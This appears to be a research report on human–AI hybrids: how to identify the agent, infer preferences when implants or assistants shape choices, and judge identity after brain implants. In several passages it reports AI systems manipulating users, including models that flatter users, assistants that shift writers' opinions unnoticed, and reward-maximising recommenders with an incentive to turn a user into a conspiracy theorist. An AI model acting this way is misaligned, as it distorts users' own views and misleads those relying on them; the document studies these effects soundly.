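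Kenton and colleagues' closest example to a hybrid is a human and a robot that share a goal. The human knows what she prefers, and the robot must infer her preferences from her decisions. Because all the decisions serve the same goal, the algorithm assigns them to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this a mistake, which occurs because the case violates one of their assumptions, and hope to correct it in later work.

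Counting a hybrid as a single agent might sometimes be right. A decoder that tries only to type what Marta means is plausibly part of her. But the algorithm would also merge her with a perfectly aligned robot in another room, or with a friend who had exactly the same goal. It can help detect a device that works against its user, but it can't distinguish a part of the user from a separate agent that shares her goals.

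The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts their rewards. The actor is trained to follow the critic's advice, and the critic is trained to predict accurately, so a detailed model contains two agents. A coarser model leaves out the critic's advice and contains one agent that seeks reward. Both models are accurate. A person and her AI adviser could likewise be two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model, without any change in how they live.

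### Levin's region of concern

The biologist Michael Levin comes closest to discussing hybrids directly. According to *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), he describes a self as a region of space and time, centred on the organism, within which it takes measurements and acts. The region can grow or shrink depending on what the organism is coupled to. Levin also expects new agents to form from combinations of living and engineered material, including cyborgs and *hybrots*, which are robots with living neural tissue.

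In a position paper, Gutoreva and colleagues extend Levin's account to people who use AI, and conclude that sustained integration with AI really expands the boundary of the self. They do not measure anyone's boundary.

It is also unclear why measuring and acting on a region should make it part of someone's self. A landlord who controls a building's heating measures and changes the temperature in his tenants' flats, but the tenants aren't part of him. The vendor of Marta's implant records activity in her brain and changes how her device responds. If measuring and acting were enough, Marta would be part of the vendor at least as much as the implant is part of her.

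Gutoreva and colleagues suggest estimating how closely a person and an AI are coupled from the mutual information between their decisions over repeated interactions. This would be fairly easy to calculate, but mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the person is leading the AI or following it. When D copies the server and H copies D, the histories of D and H share about one bit per step, and they would share just as much if D copied H. Mutual information could also arise without any coupling, for example if the person and the AI had both read the same newspaper.

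### A boundary in the model or in the world

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, objects to using Markov blankets to settle where a mind or an organism ends. The paper distinguishes a *Pearl blanket*, a feature of a statistical model that helps researchers calculate, from a *Friston blanket*, which is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. It argues that writers on the free energy principle often treat the first as though it were the second, and so mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the system being modelled.

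Those writers therefore face a dilemma. Pearl blankets are mathematically sound but reveal little about what minds are. Friston blankets require further assumptions about reality, and any conclusions then depend mostly on those assumptions. The debate on the extended mind supports this view. Jakob Hohwy has used Markov blankets to argue that the mind stays within the brain, while Clark has used them to argue that it can extend into the world, so the blanket alone can't have settled where the mind ends.

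The paper attracted dozens of published commentaries. One suggests that the difference lies in the model that determines a blanket rather than in the type of blanket, and considers what a model would need for its blanket to mark a physical boundary. Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston also replied in 2022, arguing that the free energy principle is openly a model, and that using it to describe systems which behave as if they modelled their surroundings doesn't confuse map and territory.

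These replies make the method easier to defend, but not much more useful for deciding who counts. If the model determines the blanket, then whoever chooses the model strongly influences where the person ends. This objection applies a little less to Critch's version, because his four parts are meant to describe the whole world rather than a simplified picture of it, but someone still has to decide which physical details go into which part. Krakauer and colleagues make a more modest claim, describing their measures as different "windows" on individuality.

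### The choice of variables and timescale

In the bit-copying example, whether H counts as an individual depends on the timescale. When H and D copy each other, H's bit goes to D and comes back two steps later. An observer who records only every second step will see H holding the same bit forever and conclude that H is a closed individual that does not depend on D. Neither this observer nor one who records every step is mistaken. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is critical and that researchers can seldom know the right one in advance, but they expect the search for individuals to support some choices over others.

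Leaving out a variable can change the answer just as much. If nobody records the vendor's server, its bits look like noise inside D, and the pair seems closed because no measured variable outside it helps predict what it will do. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar effect in their method. When a model omits a decision but includes the variables it affects, the algorithm labels those variables as decisions. If a model of Marta's driving software left out the vendor's lawyers, their choice of a lower risk limit could appear to be the implant's decision, or even Marta's.

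Rare events are another difficulty. Suppose the vendor updates the implant once a year. If Critch's infiltration is averaged over every second of that year, a single update will barely change it, whereas the update will show up in the maximum. Neither measure will detect the vendor's power to rewrite the decoder if the vendor hasn't used it yet. An engineer can intervene deliberately to test what the device would do after an update, but this helps only if she thinks to include the vendor in the experiment.

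Some of these choices unavoidably depend on what people care about. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to pick variables that represent aspects of the world "that we are concerned with" and that somebody knows how to measure and change. This advice is sensible, but it means that modellers must judge what matters before they can calculate where the agent ends.

More data won't always settle the matter either. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) studies patterns in simple computer-generated worlds and points out that no informational property of their contents can tell two exact copies apart. The paper instead separates individuals by the information they share when someone intervenes on them. Copying doesn't affect Krakauer's measures in the same way, because they assess one candidate at a time, but this means that someone has to propose the candidates.

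### Units, interests and authority

Even with perfect data and an agreed model, these tests would identify only causal or informational units. They would not show whether a unit has interests or whether anyone should follow its instructions. In the bit-copying example, the server that produces random numbers makes the unit closed, but it gives an AI no interests to protect and no wishes to follow. H is the only part of the unit that could be harmed, although she contributes almost nothing to what it does.

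The amount of information is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that at each step D copies H's bit with probability 0.9 and a random server bit otherwise. The server contributes only about 0.05 bits per step. This would be a nuisance in most of Marta's typing, but far more serious if a server bit changed a "no" to a "yes" on a surgical consent form.

Critch tries to connect boundaries with how agents should treat each other. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Information crosses in both directions, but Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's decision process leads Bailey to open it. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems because it helps them coordinate, though he labels this speculation.

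The idea suits implants quite well. Implant surgery crosses nearly every boundary a patient has, but she consented to it. Whether an update to the implant violates her boundary would likewise depend on her consent, not on how much information it lets in.

But this idea works only if Marta's decision process is still her own. If the implant has been changing her mood for years, it may be part of the reason she agrees to the next update. Under Critch's formula, her decision process counts as intact if we can predict her actions from it without reference to the environment. If the electrodes count as part of her boundary, Marta could pass this test even after the implant had thoroughly manipulated her. The AI assistant would still need a way to distinguish what she wants from what the implant has led her to choose.

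## Learning what a hybrid wants when the machine shapes its choices

An AI system that serves someone has to find out what she wants, usually through *preference inference*, which means estimating what an agent wants from what it chooses, says or signals. If Marta buys wine every evening, her shopping assistant infers that she likes wine. This works only to the extent that the choices are her own, and the assistant can't tell from her purchases alone whether an implant or a chatbot helped produce them.

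### The assistance game

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and the system learns to act so that its total score is high. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system instead calculates a person's reward function from her behaviour, on the assumption that she acts well by that function.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in relying on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behavior, for alignment. First, a robot that adopted her reward function as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want her to have some. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left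 on the hotplate.

Researchers now often call their alternative an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and its main parts are:

- a set of states the world can be in
- one set of actions for H and a separate set for R
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a parameter θ, fixed for the whole game, which describes what H wants and which only H observes
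- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive.

At each step, both players act and see what the other did. R starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches H. Because R's payoff is H's reward, R gains by learning about θ and H gains by teaching R about it.

In one example, a human, H, and a robot, R, make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. H first makes two items, then R makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Considering only her own two items, H would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But R might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, R can infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of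 each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on R's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the behaviour that would be best for H on her own is, in general, not the best when a robot is learning from her.

The definition assumes that H chooses her own actions, using a policy that depends on θ and on what she has seen so far. This fails if she acts through a device, because the action R sees then comes from both H and the device, and the device's contribution may depend on its vendor's goals or other customers' habits instead of θ. A device can also spoil H's teaching. She rarely makes one of each, so a decoder that has learned her habits might "correct" that choice to two paperclips, just as a phone corrects an unusual surname.

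Adding the device to the game as a third player would describe the situation accurately, but R still couldn't identify H's contribution unless it observed the device's actions separately. A closed-loop implant that alters H's mood also breaks the assumption that θ is fixed.

### One observed rate, many possible people

An example devised for this report illustrates how little a combined action can reveal. Without a device, a person picks A over B with probability p. A device then replaces her choice with A with probability w, whatever she picked. The assistant therefore observes A at the rate

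(1 − w)p + w.

Suppose that the observed rate is 0.7. The table gives three of the explanations that fit.

| w | p | What she would pick unaided | Rate of A if w were halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | Mostly A | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | A and B equally often | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Always B | 0.35 |

An assistant that chose A for her would usually please the first person, make no difference to the second and always disappoint the third. More data of the same kind doesn't help. After 1,000 choices, the assistant would know the observed rate to within about three percentage points, but p could still be anything from 0 to about 0.7. If the device might also sometimes substitute B, p could be anything from 0 to 1.

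*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result, which applies even to people without devices. The paper describes a person as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless.

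Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be:

- She wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails every time.

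For any sensible account of what she wants, an equally simple one says that she wants the opposite and plans against her own wants. The sensible account is probably more complex than other absurd ones, since it has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number distorts the price she would pay for chocolate more than the price she would pay for wine.

People still guess each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, we assume that someone who keeps reaching for a glass wants a drink. It is less clear that we should assume this when the person's arm is robotic and a drinks company has sponsored its software, since the software may be causing the reaching.

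In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the device in the substitution example is part of the planner. Engineers could in principle measure w because it is a property of a machine, but nobody can directly inspect the rest of a person's planner. If w were measured, the assistant would face only the difficulty it has with everyone else, which is inferring what a person wants without knowing how she turns her wants into choices.

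Armstrong and Mindermann also use planners and rewards to define manipulation. An AI *overrides* a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. Their examples range from manipulative adverts to drugs and coercive brain surgery. Her behaviour after the surgery is equally consistent with her rationally pursuing new wishes and with the surgeon having taken over her behaviour while her wishes stayed the same.

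This definition has no neutral starting point, so an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that an AI serving such a person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They add that their framework doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Without those ideas, the maker of a closed-loop implant could defend almost any change to a patient's behaviour as a correction of her planner.

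### When many people use the same device

Substitution can do more damage when people decide together. Suppose, in another of this report's own examples, that 100 people vote between A and B, with 50 wanting each. Sixty of them, 30 from each side, vote through the same device, which has a 0.4 probability of replacing each vote with a vote for A. This makes no difference to the 30 users who want A anyway, but it changes an expected 12 of the other 30 votes. The vendor, who has no vote, therefore raises A's expected total from 50 to 62. The chance that the device changes no votes and leaves the tie in place is less than one in four million.

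Voters' ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out, because some people press A by accident and others press B, but the device's errors all favor the same option. They are also hard to spot, since each person votes only once and 62 to 38 is a believable result. An AI that learned the group's values from the vote would mistake the vendor's preference for the public's.

Language models seem to push many people's words in the same direction. Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues at Oxford gave models from several providers human-written texts on contested topics and asked for improved social media posts. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models changed the positions in the posts even when told to preserve the meaning. Different models tended to shift posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control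 and against the death penalty. The researchers also recreated a feature on X that explains posts to readers, and found that it supported posts against abortion more than posts for abortion rights. They traced this to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A company may therefore be able to change the equivalent of w for all its users by editing one instruction.

The researchers also used network data from X and Facebook to simulate how such posts would spread. In the simulation, small biases accumulated and shifted the opinions of whole communities. This is weaker evidence than the tests of the models, because the result depends on how strongly the simulated people respond to each other's posts.

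### Changes to people's words and judgements

In both examples the device changes what people appear to choose, but their own inclinations stay the same. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found changes of this kind in essays. In their user study, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. They also had models use experts' feedback to revise essays that people had written in 2021. Humans who revised the same essays shifted the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models shifted it further and mostly in one direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

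An AI that read the neutral essays to learn the writers' views might mistake committed people for undecided ones. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore defines distortion by how readers perceive the writer and her opinions rather than by how much the text has changed.

Other experiments suggest that AI also changes people's own judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of them with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants gave this answer 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers exaggerated the slight bias, classifying 65% of new groups as more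 sad.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network as a partner. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last of six rounds. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. People whose partners were other humans showed no clear increase.

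In a further experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased by a similar amount. Yet participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so we can't rely on users to tell us how much a device has affected them.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. At first, they chose White men 32.4% of the time. After they saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, this rose to 38.2%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long these effects last.

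None of this proves that AI changed what anyone wanted, since a person can misjudge a face without wanting anything different. Experiments on writing assistants come closer to showing this. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey about their own attitudes. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that using such an assistant feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

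Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, tested the same idea on other topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. In one experiment, the suggestions favoured standardised tests in education. In the other, they supported genetically modified crops and fracking, and opposed the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) reports that 30.8% of the assisted participants rejected the suggestions in the first experiment, and 35.3% in the second. The second experiment also recorded participants' views beforehand, and those views moved towards the assistant's position.

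A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that people's opinions shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made little difference. If so, deleting the assistant's words from an essay would not recover what the writer would otherwise have thought.

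The researchers deliberately made these assistants biased and measured attitudes after a single writing task, so the experiments are better evidence of what an assistant can do than of what commercial assistants usually do. An everyday assistant may influence people more by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading models commonly flatter their users. This can make users less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and can lead them to trust and depend on the AI more. If Marta consulted such an assistant about a quarrel with her sister, she might come to want an apology instead of a reconciliation, and the assistant would then help her demand the apology.

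In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that people may turn to assistants even when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. An assistant could then influence the aims that many of a person's smaller choices depend on.

### Echoborgs and "System 0"

In the substitution example, w can be as high as 1, at which point the device determines everything. The social psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, of the London School of Economics, studied people in roughly this position and in 2014 coined the word *echoborg* for a person whose words come wholly or partly from an AI. In their experiments, participants talked face to face with someone who repeated the replies of a chatbot called Cleverbot after a short delay. Most participants who were not told about the chatbot did not sense that they were dealing with a machine, although Cleverbot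 was far less fluent than today's models.

An AI that listened to such a conversation could learn a lot about Cleverbot but nothing about the speaker's opinions, only that she had agreed to repeat its words. She could stop whenever she liked, but someone who can speak only through a decoder can't easily disown its output, because any protest would have to go through the decoder too.

Machines can also influence a choice before anyone makes it. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Chiriatti and colleagues propose adding a *System 0*, in which AI filters information and options before the person becomes aware of them. Gutoreva and colleagues cite recommender systems as an example, and use System 0 to argue for aligning the person and the AI as one system. They acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct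 empirical validation.

This kind of influence would be very hard to detect from choices alone. Suppose a device never replaces Marta's choice, but leaves B off the menu 40% of the time. If she is indifferent between A and B, she picks A whenever it is the only option and half of the remaining time, for a total of 70%. This is the same result as in the table's second row, even though she made every choice herself.

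Glickman and Sharot's results are compatible with System 0, but ordinary learning from a trusted partner could also explain them. To show that System 0 is a distinct mode of thinking, researchers would need to find an effect that such learning can't explain. Either way, an assistant would benefit from knowing which options Marta saw.

### Logging, switching off and turning down

The most obvious remedy is for the device to log its contributions. If the log marked 400 of 1,000 choices as substitutions, the assistant could discard them, find A in about half of the remaining 600, and conclude that p is 0.5. The log should also record any options the device left out.

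A real typing implant may combine a noisy brain signal with a language model's guess about the next word. In that case, Marta has made no finished choice for the log to recover. Engineers could record each word's estimated probability before and after the language model adjusted it. But if someone can't speak or move, the unadjusted signal may be unintelligible. The log would then show that the machine contributed a great deal, but not what that person would have said without it. A log also wouldn't capture a bias that Marta had already learned from the machine.

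Comparing her choices with the device on and off is a more direct test. If Marta picks A 70% of the time with it on and 50% with it off, then p is 0.5 and w is 0.4, as long as her own inclination is the same in both conditions, which it may not be. If she has learned the device's bias, she will keep some of it when the device is off, and the comparison will underestimate the device's influence. She might also choose differently without the device because she is tired or frightened.

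The comparison works least well for people who can't function without the device. A paralysed person whose decoder is off may be unable to make any choice that others can observe. Someone whose implant controls her epilepsy may have seizures when it is off, and there is little reason to think that what she says just after one reflects her true wishes.

Turning the influence down may be safer than switching the device off. The last column of the table shows that if w were halved, A would appear 70%, 60% or 35% of the time, depending on which explanation was right. An engineer could therefore distinguish the three explanations without depriving the person of her device. This works only if some setting reduces the substitutions and changes nothing else. Stimulation that affects mood probably has no such setting, because a lower dose changes the patient's wishes as well as the device's contribution.

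A person may also have a second way to communicate, such as blinking for yes and no. This is too slow for conversation, but it could confirm a few important decisions. People who are completely locked in have no voluntary movement, so they can't communicate this way.

### Modelling wishes that the machine can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that what a person wants stays fixed. In its model, θ is the person's present cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each AI action can change both the world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function.

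In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. The AI should never show him any by his original standards, but should always do so by his new ones. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by all the standards a person could come to have.

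An AI that maximises the scores Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks have much the same incentive. An AI that goes by Bob's initial wishes seems safer, but it would have a reason to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

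We can't tell from the scores alone which influence is good. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob hates until he gets fit. The scores could be the same, but many people would now approve of the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose wishes change. Each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can't act in many situations.

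Doing nothing lets Bob return to his natural state, but a patient who depends on a closed-loop implant may have no equivalent option. Her illness returns if the implant stops and may change what she wants, while the implant keeps influencing her if it continues. Her clinic has to choose some setting, and she might approve of whichever one it chose once she had lived with it. The model can represent all of this, but it doesn't determine which of her possible wishes should count. That problem becomes harder when her values drift over many years.

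### Reading the brain directly

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, proposes learning from brain signals instead of relying only on what people choose or say. He coined the term *passive brain-computer interface* for a device that decodes mental states without surgery or any effort from the user. AI companies already train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Zander believes continuous feedback from the brain could work much better. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls his approach "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He co-founded Zander Labs, which works on this technology, so he has an interest in its success.

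Brain signals could help with substitution in particular. If Marta picked B and the screen showed A, her brain might react to the error. An assistant that detected this reaction would have a reason to check, even if she couldn't speak.

But a person's reactions can differ from their preferences. Marta may be annoyed by a reminder of a dental appointment that she intends to keep. In an assistance game she could decide what to teach the robot, whereas a passive device also picks up reactions that she would rather ignore or keep private. Zander himself warns that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate people, and doubts that regulation alone would prevent it.

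Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to explain a deeper difficulty. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could see how she reached her decision. To see this in a brain, we would have to know what its patterns of activity stand for.

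Researchers usually learn what brain signals reveal about people's wishes by matching the signals with what people say and do. If a device has already shaped what they say and do, the decoder may treat the device's influence as part of their wishes. Training the decoder before a person depends on her device would help, for example while a patient with ALS can still speak. But her brain signals and her wishes may both change as the disease progresses. Once she has no other way to communicate, nobody can check the decoder independently, because any answer she gives comes through it.

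## Which self counts when a hybrid changes, loses a part or is copied

Suppose Marta told her AI assistant ten years ago never to help her sell her mother's house, however much she begged. She has since received an implant that adjusts her mood, and now she wants the assistant to find a buyer. The assistant has a clear record of both wishes, so inferring her preferences more accurately won't help. It has to choose between them, and the choice seems to depend partly on whether she is still the person who gave the first instruction.

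### Three accounts of personal identity

Theories of personal identity try to explain what makes someone the same person at two times. On the *organism view*, each of us is a human animal and continues to exist as long as that animal stays alive. Eric Olson defended a version of it in *The Human Animal* (1997). On this view, survival doesn't depend on memory or character, so Marta would still exist if she lost both and fell into a permanent coma.

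On the *psychological continuity* view, a person survives only if her mind continues. Derek Parfit gave this idea its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An earlier and a later person are psychologically *connected* if there are direct links between them, such as the later one remembering what the earlier one did or carrying out her plans. The connection is strong if there are at least half as many links as almost everyone has from one day to the next. The two are *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages runs from one to the other. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six and still be continuous with the six-year-old. The view also needs a rule against branching, because one person can't be identical with two.

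Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explain his reasoning with the example of teleportation. A machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the data to a second machine, which builds an exact copy. Parfit first called this "about as good as ordinary survival" and removed the word "about" in later work.

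If the machines make mistakes, one traveller might come out with a new favourite ice cream, an astrophysicist might come out believing that the Earth is flat, and "Angela Merkel" might come out as "Donald Trump". No single brain cell could mark the point where one person ends and another begins. Parfit calls "Is it still her?" an *empty question* in the middle cases, because someone who knew every fact about what had happened would have nothing left to find out. Psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, and connectedness comes in degrees.

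Karpus and Strasser extend this idea and suggest that a person's continued existence may itself come in degrees. They also point out that Parfit's theory doesn't require a biological brain. Parfit held that there is no soul, or any other fact about a person, beyond the facts about her brain and body. Karpus and Strasser limit their statement of this view to natural circumstances and mention a cyborg as an exception. For Marta, the facts would presumably have to include those about her implant.

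### Replacing a brain part by part

The organism view implies, surprisingly, that the woman whose surgeons replace her brain part by part is still the same living animal after they replace her cortex. They leave the rest of her body alone, so an artificial piece of cortex is much like an artificial hip. She would still be the same animal even if the devices were faulty and gave her a stranger's memories. The brainstem is a harder case because it keeps her breathing, and it is less clear that an animal survives when a machine takes over that kind of work.

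The difficulty is greatest if the surgeons go on to replace her heart, skin and bones until no living cell remains. She may talk and joke as before, but it is hard to call the result an animal. Olson denies that anyone could survive this, so he has to hold that she died at some point during the operations, although neither she nor anyone else noticed.

Matthew Liao, who also defends the organism view, argued in "Twinning, Inorganic Replacement and the Organism View" (2010) that it doesn't have this consequence. He holds that an organism lasts as long as it can regulate and coordinate its own life processes, and that inorganic parts might be able to do this. On his account, the woman can survive, but this weakens the contrast between living things and machines that made the view distinctive. It also makes her survival depend on which of the devices' activities we call life processes.

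On the psychological view, she survives if the devices preserve enough of her mind. Suppose she has 100 operations, each of which replaces a random 1% of her memories, plans and habits with new ones. (The numbers are this report's own.) Each stage is strongly connected to the next, since they share 99%. Her direct links to the original woman fall below half at the 69th operation, and about 37% remain at the end. On this view she is still the same person, because she is continuous with the original woman. But Parfit gave connectedness more weight than continuity, so for him much of what matters has been lost.

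Parfit also compared two ways to replace a brain with a replica. In one, a surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a copy of that part. In the other, the surgeon removes every part before inserting any copies. Someone who believes we are our brains might say the patient survives the first procedure and dies in the second. Parfit found it hard to believe that so much could depend on the order of the steps when both procedures produce identical brains.

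For an AI assistant that holds old instructions from such a patient, the psychological accounts seem more relevant than the organism view. A principal directs the assistant through her wishes, and the organism view would keep her instructions in force even if nothing remained of the mind that gave them. The organism view is better suited to beneficiaries, since a patient who has lost all her memories still has a body that can hurt. Parfit's account explains why no single operation seems decisive, but it provides only a degree of connection, and the assistant must still either obey the old instruction or set it aside.

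### What users of an advisory implant reported

Some people with brain implants have described how the device affected their sense of who they were. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people who received an experimental epilepsy implant in an Australian trial. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm fitted to each patient checked this activity for signs of a coming seizure, and a hand-held unit displayed a warning. The implant did not stimulate the brain, so it influenced its users through the information it gave them.

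Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of them, Patient 1, added that it hadn't changed him as a person. A fifth, Patient 4, ignored the signals and "kept on doing my own thing". The effects on the sense of self were strongest in two patients, who had opposite experiences. Patient 6 at first found the device "like an alien", but later said that "it became me" and that with it she had found herself. Patient 3 had never thought of herself as an epileptic and had more or less pretended that her seizures didn't exist. The device kept beeping and showing red, which made her feel sick and different from everyone else all the time, and she became depressed again.

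Gilbert and colleagues say that these findings don't generalise to other patients, and that a patient's account of how she has changed may be inaccurate. They still think it may be permissible to refuse such an implant to someone who already has difficulties with her self-image related to her illness, at least until more is known. *Narrative Devices*, a later philosophical paper, rereads the interviews and considers the original analysis too narrow, because information can affect a person's identity in more ways than the two striking cases suggest. If so, the count of two in six may be too low. An AI assistant that tells its user unwelcome truths about herself might have similar effects without surgery.

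### Losing a device that has become part of oneself

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) uses interviews over six years to describe what happened to one participant in the epilepsy trial. Ethicists call her Patient R, and journalists have identified her as Rita Leggett. Her words in jmason.ie (2024), a blog that excerpts a magazine article about her, closely resemble those of Patient 6, so the two are probably the same person and not separate cases of fusion with the device.

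Leggett was at the hairdresser when her implant first alerted her to a coming seizure. According to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the warning gave her time to get home and into bed. She lived with the implant for about three years, until its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. The trial team let her keep it for as long as they could, but surgeons removed it because the company would no longer be there to help if the battery failed or the wound became infected. She agreed to the operation but hadn't wanted to lose the implant. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook report that she suffered lasting trauma, and say the removal took away abilities to act that she had gained only with the device.

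Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, assess whether the removal violated her rights under two theories of mind, one in which the mind can extend into devices and one in which it stays inside the organism. Ienca told a magazine, in remarks the Star-Telegram later quoted, that if an implant can become part of the self, nobody should remove it without consent except for medical reasons. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that some writers see an element of coercion even in medically justified removals.

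People who join implant trials often sign a form that allows researchers to remove the device when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, separate two questions about this consent. The first is whether it was valid when the participant signed. The second is whether it still has authority once she depends on the device and experiences it as part of herself. She may have signed freely and with all the available information, but she couldn't have known what it would be like to live with the implant and then lose it.

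On all three accounts of identity, the Leggett on whom the surgeons operated was plainly the same person who had signed up, or very strongly connected to her. She remembered signing up, and the trial team recognised her. The evidence therefore doesn't support saying that the person who signed no longer existed. Zhao and Lin write that the earlier and later "I" differ in ethically relevant respects, but their argument depends only on a change in what she knew and what she stood to lose.

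### Whether deep brain stimulation changes personality

The evidence on stimulation comes mainly from *deep brain stimulation*, or DBS, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to the brain. Doctors use it most often for Parkinson's disease. A few striking reports, such as that of a patient who felt like an electric doll, led many ethicists to write about DBS as a threat to the self. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found little evidence that DBS changes personality, with far more theoretical papers than studies with new data. They also worried that unfounded fears might lead patients to refuse a useful treatment.

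Frederic Gilbert had collected some patients' accounts himself and was not dismissing them. For *I Miss Being Me*, he, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease after deep brain stimulation (DBS). Those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery tended to feel more estranged from themselves afterwards.

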